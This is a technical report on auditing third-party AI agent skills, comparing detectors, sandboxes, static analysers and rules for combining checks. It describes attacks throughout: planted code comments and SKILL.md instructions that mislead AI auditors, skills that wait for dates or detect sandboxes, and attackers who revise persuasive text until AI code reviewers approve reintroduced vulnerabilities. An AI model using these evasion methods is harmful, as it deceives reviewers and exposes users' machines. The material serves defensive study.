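- **Filtering.** Another model labels each comment as verifiable or unverifiable from the visible code. The detector never sees the unverifiable ones.

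The table shows how often the attack still succeeded.

| Defence | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG | VulTrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 91.2% | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| Instruction to distrust comments | 93.9% | 93.8% | 42.3% | 99.0% |
| Code-first reasoning | 91.3% | 92.9% | 48.6% | 100.0% |
| Separate verdict | 49.6% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 96.2% |
| Filtering (existing comments only) | 2.5% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

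The last row comes from an easier test, because Wu and Nita-Rotaru ran the filter on the strongest comments from the earlier attacks and did not let the attacker revise them against the filter. An attacker who adapts to the filter would probably do better than 3%, though filtering may well still be the best of the four defences. The detectors are also modest by current standards. OpenVul and VulnLLM-R are small specialised models, and the other two run on GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The differences between defences are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

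An instruction does little because the comment is still in the model's input. The detectors' output often labeled the comment as untrusted and cited the policy, but the detectors still relied on the comment. A separate call avoids this because the model forms its first verdict without the comment.

That advantage lasts only if later steps preserve the first verdict. VulTrial stages a debate in which one agent defends the code, and that agent could persuade the others to drop a correct finding. Vul-RAG looks up similar past flaws again after the comment has appeared, and the new material could override the earlier analysis. The separate verdict did no better there than the plain instruction. A company that adopts this defence should let the later reader add findings but require it to cite a line of code before dropping one.

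The separate verdict and the filter each add at least one model call. The filter can also remove honest comments that explain a real constraint, and Wu and Nita-Rotaru do not report how often this happened. The person who reviews the case should still see any comment the filter removes. The filter is itself a model reading hostile text, so it needs the same confinement as any other model that does so.

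### Letting attention choose the passages

Locate-and-Judge, the detector that Etteib and colleagues built, divides the work differently. One model determines where to look, and another decides what the passage means. It relies on attention, the set of weights that determine how much each earlier token affects a model's processing of the current one. Their premise is that a planted instruction can't work unless it draws the attention of the model that reads it. The detector works as follows:

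1. A program splits SKILL.md into passages along its headings, paragraphs, lists and code blocks.
2. A very small model, with half a billion parameters, reads the skill and a prompt to understand its operational instructions. The prompt doesn't ask whether the skill is malicious.
3. For each token in the skill, a program averages the attention it receives from the closing prompt across the model's last four layers. It then adds up these averages within each passage.
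4. The program keeps the five passages with the highest totals.
5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the judge, reads each of the five with a little surrounding text and estimates the probability that it is malicious. The detector flags the skill if the highest estimate exceeds a threshold.

The small model gives no opinion, so an assurance has no verdict to change at that stage. The judge remains open to persuasion.

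Etteib and colleagues scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces and compared the detector with the same judge reading each skill in full. Two of the researchers reviewed 359 flagged skills. They confirmed 131 as malicious and 27 as false alarms, classed 80 as offensive security tools, and could not agree on 121.

| | Locate-and-Judge | Same judge, full text |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed malicious skills flagged | 109 of 131 (83%) | 81 of 131 (62%) |
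| Those disguised as ordinary tools | 68 of 82 (83%) | 37 of 82 (45%) |
| Confirmed false alarms | 23 | 7 |
| Text sent to the judge, per skill | 660 tokens | 1,878 tokens |
| Estimated cost of the scan | $34 | $76 |

Reading less text helped the judge most with disguised skills, in which pages of ordinary documentation surround the hostile passage. It also caused more false alarms, many of them on harmless skills that discuss malware or passwords.

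The reported precision is 83% (131 of the 158 skills that reviewers classed as either malicious or false alarms). If every disputed skill turned out to be harmless, precision would fall to 47%. The recall figures in the table are also too high for both methods, because nobody reviewed the skills that neither method flagged. In the laboratory test, where the researchers knew every answer, recall with five passages was only 52%.

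In most of the laboratory misses, the judge was shown the planted instruction and still cleared the skill. The five selected passages included the instruction in 18 of the 21 malicious skills, but the judge flagged only 11, so this happened at least seven times. A stronger judge might do better without any change to the selection step.

This makes Locate-and-Judge useful for searching a marketplace, with little compute, for skills that deserve a closer look. It can't establish that a skill is safe, because the judge reads only five passages and the detector doesn't target attacks in the scripts. Etteib and colleagues suggest a second pass over the full text to look for hostile lines that the program fails to distinguish from the surrounding text.

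### Giving the auditor something to compare with

An auditor can easily check some claims once it has a reliable reference. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in 2026 by the security firm Zscaler, describes a test of 26 models on a website that impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The fake site contained hidden text that labeled it as official. When the models also received the real DeBank site, none accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone.

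The test had one failure in each set-up, which is too few to give a reliable error rate. The direction of the result still makes sense, because a comparison lets the auditor check whether two things match instead of deciding what to trust. For the PDF skill, the company could supply its list of approved servers, the official documentation for the libraries the script uses, and the original publisher's hash if the skill claims to be a copy of a known one.

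The reference has to come from the company, through a route the skill's author can't influence. An auditor that searches the web for "the official site" may find a page written by the same attacker. Zscaler found that the people behind the fake sites had also worked to raise their search rankings.

### Correct verdicts with wrong reasons

A correct verdict does not prove that the auditor checked anything. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) had two security experts read the explanations that four models gave for 64 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions. Between 19% and 34% of the answers relied on claims about code or conventions that the models had not seen. Claude Sonnet 5 supported 44% of its answers with outside knowledge, such as a known vulnerability, and 61% of those claims were wrong.

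In one of the paper's examples, an honest but outdated comment misled the model. A function removes an entry from an index, frees its memory a few lines later, and then uses it again, which is a real flaw. The comment implies that the removal step already frees the memory. The model relied on the comment and reported the right type of flaw on the wrong line. A developer who trusted the explanation would have repaired code that was not broken.

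Hu and colleagues propose replacing the free-form explanation with a structured record, in which the model must list the variables, each operation on them, the path through the code, and the rule the code breaks. A program called VERA then compares most of the record with the source code. It checks, for example, that every listed operation exists, that the record omits none, and that the verdict follows from the entries. In records from six models, errors were about as common when the verdict was correct as when it was wrong. The verdict conflicted with the stated reasons in 64% of the correct cases and 59% of the wrong ones.

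Unsupported assumptions were harder to catch, because a program can't recognise one by its form. VERA uses a model to find them, and how many it catches depends heavily on the model. When the researchers planted such assumptions, GPT-4.1 caught 20–47% of them (depending on the type of flaw), DeepSeek-V3 41–55%, and Mistral Large 90–100%.

To be reliable, a report needs independent checks as well as a tidy layout. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, asked models to accept or reject software fixes written by coding agents. They distinguish between an agent's own account, organised but unchecked evidence, and independently checked evidence. With organised but unchecked evidence, GPT-4.1 caught 69% of the defective fixes but also rejected 62% of the good ones. With results from the official tests, it classified all 122 fixes correctly.

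An auditor checking a stranger's skill has no official tests to run. Guo and colleagues had a model write tests and kept only those that failed on the original, unfixed code. Fixes that failed such a test were defective 82% of the time, but fixes that passed were correct only 30% of the time. A failed check can therefore justify a finding, but one passed check is poor grounds for clearing the skill. The researchers also recommend keeping "uncertain" as a permitted answer, because a forced choice hides unresolved cases.

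### A report that ties every answer to code

An audit report should hold clearances to the same standard as findings, although a clearance has no offending line to quote. VERA's completeness check suggests a solution, which is to have a program list everything the code does and make the reader account for each item. Applied to the scripts in a skill, the process could run as follows:

1. A program lists every call and import in the script, with line numbers.
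2. A first reader answers the questions in the audit brief from the code without comments.
3. A second reader splits the comments into separate claims. It marks each one "confirmed", "refuted" or "unclear", and cites the line that decides it.
4. A third reader receives the complete file, the first reader's answers and the checked claims. It can add findings, but has to cite code to remove one.
5. A program checks the form, including that every item on the list has an answer. If the only support for a clearance is a comment or an unclear claim, the program changes the answer to "cannot tell".

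The second reader also extracts the claims in SKILL.md and checks them against the scripts and the company's references. Similarly, in *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* (2026), a program compares the locations named in the small reviewer model's explanation with the results of a fresh run of Semgrep, a static-analysis tool.

Suppose fill_form.py contains this harmless function, which produces the labels for a form's pages:

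```
31  def page_labels(total):
32      # Safe: rejects totals above 500. Approved by the security team.
33      return [f"Page {n} of {total}" for n in range(1, total + 1)]
```

The comment makes two claims, and the first is false. The report on the function would look like this:

| Claim or question | Answer | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim: the function rejects totals above 500 | Refuted | Line 33 uses the total without comparing it with a limit | Second reader |
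| Claim: the security team approved the function | Unclear | No line can settle this | Author's word only, so it carries no weight |
| Can the function open files, start programs or use the network? | No | Its only call is to `range` on line 33, which counts through the page numbers | Program's list of calls |
| Does it match the stated purpose? | Yes | Line 33 creates page labels | First reader |
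| Does it contain an accidental flaw? | Cannot tell | A huge total on line 33 could slow the script or exhaust its memory; the code that supplies the total decides whether this can happen | Third reader, prompted by the refuted claim |
| Is there evidence of intent to harm? | Cannot tell | Line 32 is false, but it may describe an older version | A person should read the comment |

The false comment doesn't prove that the function is safe or harmful. Because the first claim is false, the auditor needs to know what happens without a limit, and can find out by reading the code that calls the function. The company can check the second claim with its security team. The answer about files, programs and the network depends only on the list of calls, so deleting the comment wouldn't change it.

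If a script builds a function's name while it runs, the list's entry for that call should stay at "cannot tell" until someone has examined it. A list that looks complete may still have gaps. When Hu and colleagues planted errors in the lists of variables and operations, VERA's check caught 53–68% of them and raised no false alarms.

If the third reader had accepted the comment, it might have cited line 32 and reported that the function has no flaw because it rejects large totals. The program would have changed that answer to "cannot tell" because line 32 is a comment. The program would not have caught a reader that cited line 33 and misread it.

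## Adding checks that fail in different ways

A reader may cite the right line but misread it, and asking the same model again may produce the same misreading. The company needs a check that uses a different method to catch this error.

### How much a second check adds

Suppose two checks each miss a share p of hostile skills. If their misses are unrelated, both checks miss p² of the skills. Usually, though, a skill that is hard for one check is also hard for the other. The correlation between misses, ρ, measures this. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both checks always miss the same skills. The share that gets past both is:

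p² + ρp(1 − p)

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. If each check scores 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, the chance that both miss is the product of their average scores, p², plus the covariance of the scores. The covariance is ρ times the variance of a score, which is p(1 − p) because each score equals 1 with probability p.

The table shows the result for two checks that each miss 10% of hostile skills.

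| Correlation ρ | Both checks miss | Share of the first check's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 77.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100% |

If the two checks' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second check catches 90% of all hostile skills but only 45% of those that the first check missed. A much weaker check can add more if its misses are unrelated to the first check's. One that misses 40% of hostile skills still catches 60% of those that the first check missed, so only 4% get past both (40% of the 10% that the first check missed).

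A company should therefore choose a second check by how many of the first one's misses it catches. It can measure this by running both on the same hostile skills and counting the ones that get past both. The result applies only to skills like those tested, because the correlation between the checks' failures depends on the skills as well as on the checks.

### Following data with fixed rules

A persuasive comment in the code has no effect on static analysis. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) describes a static analyser for agent code. General-purpose analysers can spot a call that runs arbitrary code, but they are poor at identifying which functions an agent can call as tools. This matters because hostile text may influence what a model passes to a tool.

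Agent Audit traces such data through Python code in four steps:

1. It marks values that an outsider might control, such as a function's inputs, a model's output or data from a web request.
2. It builds a graph of how those values move through the code.
3. It looks for code that makes a value safer, for example by escaping special characters, and lowers its confidence in a finding if there is any.
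4. It searches the graph for a path from a marked value to a dangerous operation, such as running a command or querying a database.

The program gives a finding a starting confidence of 0.90 if it is inside a function that the code declares as a tool, and 0.55 if it is inside an ordinary function. After adjusting these scores, it puts findings at 0.92 or above in its "block" category and suppresses those below 0.30. Separate scanners check for exposed passwords and keys, excessive privileges, and risky configuration for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data.

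Agent Audit found 40 of the 42 annotated flaws in 22 code samples and raised six false alarms. Semgrep, a general-purpose analyser, found 10, and Bandit, which checks Python code for security problems, found 11. Neither raised a false alarm. Part of the gap exists because ten of the flaws concern MCP configuration, which Semgrep and Bandit don't analyse.

The benchmark is small, and the team that built the tool also built the benchmark. Even if the 42 flaws were a random sample, finding 40 of them would be compatible with a true detection rate of about 84% to 99%. Six false alarms in 22 samples also give little idea of how often the tool would flag a harmless package.

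Agent Audit follows data only within a single function. If one function in fill_form.py read a password and another sent it, Agent Audit could not trace the password between them. It checks JavaScript and TypeScript only by matching patterns. One of the two flaws it missed was a credential in a Markdown file, the same format as SKILL.md. Its data-flow analysis also could not detect an instruction in SKILL.md to send every form to an outside server, because the instruction is written in prose.

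Some of the confidence adjustments suit developers checking their own code. For instance, Zhang and colleagues lower the confidence of credentials found in test and example files, but in a downloaded package, the package's author chooses which files those are. A company auditing such a package should therefore read the suppressed findings too. It should also keep the analyser's report as a separate verdict, even if it gives the findings to a model as hints, because models tend to accept a tool's report that a check exists.

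### GitHub's rules and models

GitHub offers both kinds of analysis. Its static engine, CodeQL, turns code into a database-like model and queries it for known vulnerability patterns. According to GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection* (2026), CodeQL gained a query in July that checks JavaScript and TypeScript code for system prompt injection, in which outside input gets into the developer's instructions to a model.

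In October 2026, GitHub announced a scan for AI applications that uses both language models and traditional analysis. According to *GitHub tratta gli agenti AI come software vulnerabile*, from the Italian technology site ilsoftware.it, the scan checks proposed changes for ways untrusted content could reach a model with access to tools, data or company services. It covers three main risks: indirect prompt injection, data flows that could expose sensitive information, and "excessive agency", meaning that an agent has more power than its task needs. The scan is in public preview, and its findings are advisory, so they do not block merging.

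The scan skips changes from forks, the separate copies of a repository in which outside contributors usually work. It also skips changes from Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies. A stranger's code often arrives by one of these routes, so the scan is better suited to checking a team's own agent than to auditing downloaded skills.

Two scanners on one platform don't always check the same code. GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026) describes a related feature for languages that CodeQL does not cover, such as PHP and shell scripts, so only the model analyzes a change to a PHP file. Two weeks later, GitHub's *AI Scan for repositories in public preview* (2026) introduced a scan for whole repositories. This scan also looks for problems that rules miss in languages CodeQL does cover, so the model provides a second check on that code.

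Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026) notes that GitHub suppresses any AI finding that duplicates a CodeQL alert. This saves developers time, but a company needs the duplicates to measure how far the two checks overlap. GitHub's documentation, *AI Scan for pull requests*, adds that the scan cannot produce findings once the account has used up its AI credits under a hard budget, in which case an empty list would mean that nothing had checked the code.

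### When two models make the same mistake

Adding a second language model takes only another call, but models learn from much of the same text and may have the same blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models agree when both are wrong, using collections of 349 and 71 models. On HELM, a public set of model evaluations, two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and a model from the company Writer did so on 99.9%, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them.

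Models agreed more when they shared characteristics and when they were more accurate. Using models from two vendors therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors, and replacing both models with more accurate ones could make their remaining errors more alike.

A newer benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found a similar pattern. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This comparison is slightly unfair to voting, because nobody knows which model is best until someone has marked the answers. Still, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote failed on about 14% of all questions even though some model was right.

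These percentages aren't values of ρ, because the formula depends on how often two models fail on the same items. Both studies mainly report how often models that fail on the same item choose the same wrong answer. When an auditor can only label a hostile skill "safe" or "hostile", there is only one wrong answer, so any two models that fail will agree. The legal benchmark is still relevant to an audit, because an auditor can stop an installation when one model objects, without needing a majority.

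*GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports GitHub's test of adding a second vendor's model to code review, using 219 proposed changes to open-source projects. With a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best setup that used one model. The second model therefore reduced the share of missed bugs by about an eighth at the same budget. This gain is useful, but far smaller than it would be if the two models missed bugs independently. The bugs were also accidental, and hostile authors may find tricks that work on both models.

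### Stronger scanners and stronger attackers

A second model that is much weaker than the first may miss most of what the first one misses. *SkillMutator* (Kim, Song and Shin, 2026) compared the ability of scanners with that of the models that wrote the hostile skills. Three models altered 17 of Anthropic's official skills so that the harm came from the instructions and scripts acting together, and revised them using feedback from scanners, which produced 187 hostile skills. Each row of the table shows the share of one model's skills that each of five scanners detected.

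| Writer of the skills | skill-security-scan (rules) | Snyk Agent Scan (commercial) | GPT-4o-mini as scanner | GPT-5.4-mini as scanner | GPT-5.4 as scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (48 skills) | 2.1% | 16.7% | 35.4% | 79.2% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (63 skills) | 6.4% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 71.4% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.4 (76 skills) | 7.9% | 9.2% | 23.7% | 79.0% | 86.8% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that only a scanner of comparable ability can reliably detect a strong model's attacks. The table supports part of this conclusion. The scanner's ability made a very large difference, and GPT-4o-mini was unreliable against skills written by either newer model. The writer's ability mattered much less. GPT-5.4-mini detected skills written by GPT-5.4 as often as those written by GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-4o-mini did worse on skills written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those written by the stronger GPT-5.4.

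The three sets also differ in size and content. GPT-5.4-mini refused to make its skills stealthier in 42.9% of the final rounds. GPT-5.4 also judged whether each model's report had identified the planted attack. When Claude Opus 4.7 judged instead, GPT-5.4's detection rate on its own skills fell from 86.8% to 81.6%. The company can't know which model the attacker used, so the practical advice is to use the strongest available model as the reader.

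Cost and confidentiality can make that difficult, so Kim and colleagues trained a small open model that runs on a company's own hardware. Training on examples of GPT-5.4's reasoning raised the small model's detection rate on the 76 hardest skills from 17.1% to 88.2%. On 200 real skills from the ClawHub marketplace, it flagged 73 of the 100 that ClawHub labelled suspicious and 8 of the 100 labelled clean. A scan costs about $0.004, compared with $0.028 for GPT-5.4.

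Those results make the small model a plausible replacement for GPT-5.4, but it may add little as a second check. It missed nine of the 76 skills, and GPT-5.4 missed ten. Used together, they would miss between zero and nine, depending on how many skills both missed. They probably missed many of the same ones, because the small model learned from GPT-5.4's reasoning.

### Running the skill and watching it

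Runtime testing judges a skill by what it does when an agent uses it. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for this called SkillDetonate. It runs an ordinary agent, OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, in a sandbox and has the agent carry out the skill. A set of rules then decides whether the skill is malicious, based on the recorded behaviour and not on the agent's own opinion of the skill.

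The system works as follows:

1. **It controls what the agent can read.** The skill's own files open normally. If the agent or a script tries to read a sensitive file, such as a private key, it receives a unique marker in place of the contents. The sandbox reports most other outside files as missing.
2. **It follows the marked data.** A monitor in the operating system's kernel records which processes read and write which files, start programs or use the network. If a process reads a marked file, the system treats everything that process writes afterwards as marked too. Compressing or encrypting the data doesn't remove the mark.
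3. **It follows the data through the model.** The agent sees only the marker, never the secret, so if the marker turns up in a later command, the system knows which file it came from.
4. **It includes new instructions.** A skill can create an instruction file while it runs. SkillDetonate gives the file to the agent to carry out, as though it had come with the skill.
5. **It applies two policies.** One forbids sending marked data to an address that isn't on an approved list. The other forbids writing outside approved folders and installing or running programs from untrusted sources.

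Suppose fill_form.py reads a private key, encodes it and sends it to an unknown server. A static analyser might not recognise the encoded data, and a comment calling the transfer a licence check might mislead a model. In the sandbox, the script reads a marker and sends data derived from it to an unapproved address. This breaks the confidentiality policy regardless of the comment.

Ji and colleagues compared SkillDetonate with Cisco's scanner and with a baseline in which they simply asked the same agent and model whether the skill was malicious. They used SkillJect, a benchmark of skills with planted attacks, and 622 real malicious skills from MalSkillBench that they could run in a Linux sandbox.

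| | Cisco's scanner | Agent asked for an opinion | SkillDetonate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile benchmark skills detected, all versions | 44.5% | 56.0% | 94.8% |
| Real malicious skills detected, original versions | 98.6% | 84.1% | 87.6% |
| Real malicious skills detected, two disguised versions | 10.1% and 9.6% | 79.4% and 56.6% | 83.8% and 90.5% |
| Harmless skills flagged | 11.3% | 14.0% | 2.0% |
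| Tokens per skill | 5,600 | 2,600 | 14,100 |
| Time per skill | 21 seconds | 38 seconds | 153 seconds |

The benchmark row includes a disguise from earlier research that SkillDetonate was not built to resist. Excluding the version with that disguise, its detection rate was 96.7%. On real malicious skills, its detection rate averaged 87.3% across the original and disguised versions.

Cisco's scanner did better than SkillDetonate on the original malicious skills and far worse on the disguised ones. Combining them therefore looks promising, though the averages don't show how many skills get past both. Disguise also affected the results for harmless skills. Cisco's scanner flagged 30% of those that unpacked their contents at runtime, while SkillDetonate flagged none, because unpacking a harmless file breaks neither of its policies.

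SkillDetonate gets most of its precision from tracking where data goes. When Ji and colleagues turned off this tracking, the false alarm rate rose from 2% to 16%, with almost no change in detection. A legitimate password manager must read passwords and may need to use the network, so a test that looks only for those actions will flag it. Liu and colleagues ran into the same problem in their sandbox study.

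The 2% false alarm rate comes from three false alarms on 150 harmless items, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%, and it may be higher on a marketplace with many security tools. Each test takes 153 seconds, so testing 10,000 skills would take 425 machine-hours, or less than a day on 20 machines. That is practical for a marketplace, and a company that wants one skill would wait only a few minutes.

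SkillDetonate runs hostile code in a container with a direct connection to the internet. A company testing a stranger's code should put that container inside a disposable virtual machine and keep it off the internal network.

### What a test run fails to trigger

SkillDetonate most often missed malicious real skills because the agent read a malicious instruction but didn't carry it out, which left the monitor with nothing to record. Another agent, or the same agent on another day, might follow it. A model's caution is desirable in daily use, but in a test it can prevent the behaviour the company wants to observe.

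Other skills needed a live server, an account or a key that the sandbox did not have, and a few ran past the 15-minute limit. A skill can also be harmful only on certain dates, when a form has certain contents or when the machine has certain software, as with the dormant triggers that Liu and colleagues found. It may also check whether it is running in a sandbox and do nothing harmful if it is.

Repeating a test helps only if the runs differ in something that could trigger the harm. If one form in ten triggers it, a test of 20 randomly chosen forms has a 12% chance of missing it (0.9^20). If the trigger is a date next month, 20 runs today will all miss it, so their misses have a correlation of 1 in the formula.

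Ji and colleagues suggest more realistic sandboxes, imitation online services and repeated runs with different wording. They also propose an agent trained to carry out every instruction, even those an ordinary model would refuse or skip. The company can help by choosing test cases that resemble its own work. For example, it could test the skill on made-up supplier forms with unusual file names and several dates, with the email skill also installed. None of this can prove that a skill has no hidden behaviour, because nobody can test every situation.

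Some harmful actions break neither of SkillDetonate's policies. If the PDF skill entered the wrong bank account number in a form, it would only be changing a file it is supposed to change, and it would send no data out. Detecting the error requires knowing what the form should contain. Static analysis would also miss it, but a model that reads the script and compares it with the skill's stated purpose might find the problem.

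### One alarm or a majority

The company has to turn several verdicts into a decision. Under an any-alarm rule, it stops a skill if a single check flags it. Under a majority rule, most checks have to flag it.

Suppose a marketplace receives 10,000 skills, 100 of them hostile, and runs a static analyser, a reading model and a runtime test on each one. These figures are invented to show how the rules work.

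| Kind of hostile skill | Number | Static analyser | Reading model | Runtime test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly hostile script | 40 | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Hostile instruction that the test agent follows | 25 | – | Alarm | Alarm |
| Disguised script | 15 | – | – | Alarm |
| Script that waits for a date and has a reassuring comment | 10 | Alarm | – | – |
| Hostile instruction for a situation the test does not create | 7 | – | Alarm | – |
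| Disguised script that waits for a date | 3 | – | – | – |

Alone, the static analyser catches 50 hostile skills, the model 72 and the runtime test 80. If the marketplace could add only one check to the runtime test, it would catch more hostile skills by adding the analyser than by adding the model. The runtime test and the analyser together catch 90, while the runtime test and the model catch 87, because the analyser catches more of what the runtime test misses.

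Now suppose that each check also flags 2% of the 9,900 harmless skills, and that these false alarms are independent.

| Rule | Hostile skills stopped | Harmless skills stopped | Review time at 10 minutes per skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime test alone | 80 | 198 | 46 hours |
| Any alarm | 97 | 582 | 113 hours |
| At least two of three | 65 | 12 | 13 hours |

The majority rule stops fewer hostile skills than either the model or the runtime test would alone. It discards an alarm when only one check detects the problem, which defeats the purpose of choosing checks that differ. The any-alarm rule stops all but three hostile skills but raises many more false alarms. In practice, false alarms would probably overlap, since a harmless password manager might set off all three checks. The any-alarm rule would then stop fewer harmless skills than the table shows, and the majority rule would stop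 more.

Voting makes more sense among near-identical checks whose errors are partly random. According to Help Net Security, the cheapest tier of GitHub's code review has four AI reviewers examine a change and posts a comment only if enough of them report the same problem. A bug that only one reviewer finds can therefore go unreported. That may be acceptable when the aim is to spare developers poor comments on a colleague's work, but missing a malicious line of code can compromise every user's machine.

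For a stranger's skill, the company can combine the verdicts as follows:

- **Any alarm holds the skill.** If any kind of check raises an alarm, nothing installs the skill until a person has examined the evidence.
- **Agreement sets the priority.** Skills with two or three alarms go to the front of the queue. A single alarm waits longer but does not expire.
- **Repeated runs count as one check.** The company can run the same model several times and combine the answers into one verdict, but three "safe" answers from that model cannot outvote the runtime test.
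- **A missing result is not a pass.** If a check crashes, times out or runs out of budget, its answer is "cannot tell".
- **A pass never excuses a skill from another check.** A cheap scanner can save money by rejecting obvious malware early. If the marketplace in the example ran the runtime test only on skills that the static analyser had flagged, it would never test the 40 hostile skills that the analyser misses and the runtime test would catch.

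A marketplace that doesn't have 113 hours for review can tighten a noisy check, ask authors to explain flagged behaviour, or leave flagged skills unpublished until someone has time. Reviewing flags is less work for a company that wants to install one skill. At these error rates, a harmless skill has a 5.9% chance of being held, and a person can usually examine the reason in a few minutes.

The larger version of the PDF skill contains fontfix, a compiled program without source code. The static analyser cannot trace its data, and the reading model received none of it, so both return "cannot tell". A runtime test can still run the program. If fontfix tries to send a marked file to an unapproved server, the test raises an alarm, which is enough on its own to hold the skill. If the run produces no alarm, the verdict on what fontfix can do remains "cannot tell", because another form or another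 date might produce a different result.

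## Testing the auditor against an attacker who adapts

A company that has combined several checks still needs to know how often a determined author could get a hostile skill past them. Such an author can often get a copy of the auditor, try a skill on it in private, and submit only a version that passes. Testing the checks on a fixed collection of hostile skills doesn't measure how often this would work, because nobody revised those skills after seeing the auditor's verdict.

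Suppose an auditor wrongly clears a hostile skill 10% of the time, so it scores 90% on a fixed test. If an attacker makes 20 attempts and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The auditor's error rate is the same in both cases, but the attacker needs only one error.

Attackers can also tailor their attacks to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to make a model break its own rules. Most of the defences' developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against two defences that rely on prompt wording, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded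 more than 95% of the time.

Newer models show a similar gap. In September 2026, Anthropic published results from testing several Claude models against Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5 with reasoning on, 2.68% of attempts succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and 90.93% of its attempts succeeded against the same model. Anthropic considers this test far easier for the attacker than real conditions, because Shade had practised on the test scenarios. Even so, the first success rate was low because of the attacker's limits as well as the model's strength.

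### How framing changes a verdict

*Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review* (Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in code review, starting with a controlled experiment. Six models judged each of 497 source files under five prompts, for a total of 14,910 queries. Of the files, 247 had a known vulnerability and 250 were versions that the developers had fixed. One prompt was neutral, two suggested weakly or strongly that the file had a bug, and two suggested that it had none.

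The strong claim that the code had no bug lowered GPT-4o-mini's detection rate by 93.5 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.5's by only 6.9. But Opus 4.5 may not have been good at telling buggy files from fixed ones. With the neutral prompt, it and four of the other five models also flagged at least 88% of the fixed files. The sixth, Claude 3.5 Haiku, flagged 68.4%.

The researchers examined 240 alerts on fixed files and found that 25% pointed to real bugs unrelated to the fix. For Opus 4.5 the share was 57.5%. Someone therefore has to check the items labelled harmless in a test for real bugs.

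### Revision after feedback

In that experiment, the misleading claim was in the prompt, which the company normally writes. The researchers next tested text that an attacker controls: the description of a proposed change, the commit message (the note saved with the change) and the code comments. They prepared changes that undid the fixes for 33 past vulnerabilities in 20 open-source projects. Claude Code reviewed 17 of the changes and CodeRabbit, a commercial review service, reviewed 16.

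With neutral text, Claude Code rejected 16 of the 17 changes it reviewed, and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16. Fixed templates of persuasive text gave no reliable advantage. But when a model wrote the text and revised it after each rejection, the two tools approved 32 of the 33 reintroduced flaws. Four of those 32 had also passed with neutral text, so the other 28 passed because of the persuasion.

The templates failed, which agrees with Thornton's finding that fixed comments rarely mislead a reviewer. Testing only the templates would have missed the weakness that the revisions exposed. Claude Code approved 13 of its 17 changes within two revisions and all of them within four, and each revision cost less than $2 on average. The one flaw that never passed was a call that executes text as code, which CodeRabbit flagged every time regardless of the description. This supports having a fixed rule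 for such calls.

The approvals were fairly stable. When the researchers reran each approved change five times, Claude Code approved it again in 76% of reruns and CodeRabbit in 66%. If a company required five further approvals, you would still expect at least 25% (0.76⁵) of the changes that passed Claude Code to get through, and at least 13% (0.66⁵) of those that passed CodeRabbit. The shares would be higher if some changes pass much more reliably than others. The rule would also hold up harmless changes, but this experiment can't show how many because all 33 of its changes were harmful.

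### Why attempts are not independent

The 88% calculation assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed and that no attempt affects the next. Mitropoulos and colleagues tested attackers who use their attempts differently.

| Use of the attempts | Claude Code | CodeRabbit |
|---|---|---|
| Resubmit the same rejected change with neutral text, ten times | 7 of 160 reviews approved it | 11 of 130 reviews approved it |
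| Write ten new persuasive texts without seeing any feedback | 13 of 90 passed, covering 4 of 9 flaws | 3 of 80 passed, covering 3 of 8 flaws |
| Revise the text after each rejection, up to ten times | 9 of 9 flaws passed | 8 of 9 flaws passed |

Resubmission worked less well than the formula predicts. Claude Code approved 4.4% of the resubmissions. If the attempts were independent, about six of the 16 changes should have passed at least once in ten tries, but only two did. Claude Code usually rejects a change again after rejecting it once, because it has the same reasons to reject the same code.

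Feedback has the opposite effect. The attacker learns from each rejection which objection to answer, so a later attempt is more likely to pass than the first. The comparison between revised and fresh texts slightly favours revision, because the researchers wrote fresh texts only for the 17 flaws that had already passed after revision. The difference is still large, since fresh texts got only seven of those 17 through.

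To work out its risk, a company therefore has to let someone make repeated attempts to fool the auditor, rather than put a single-attempt error rate into the formula.

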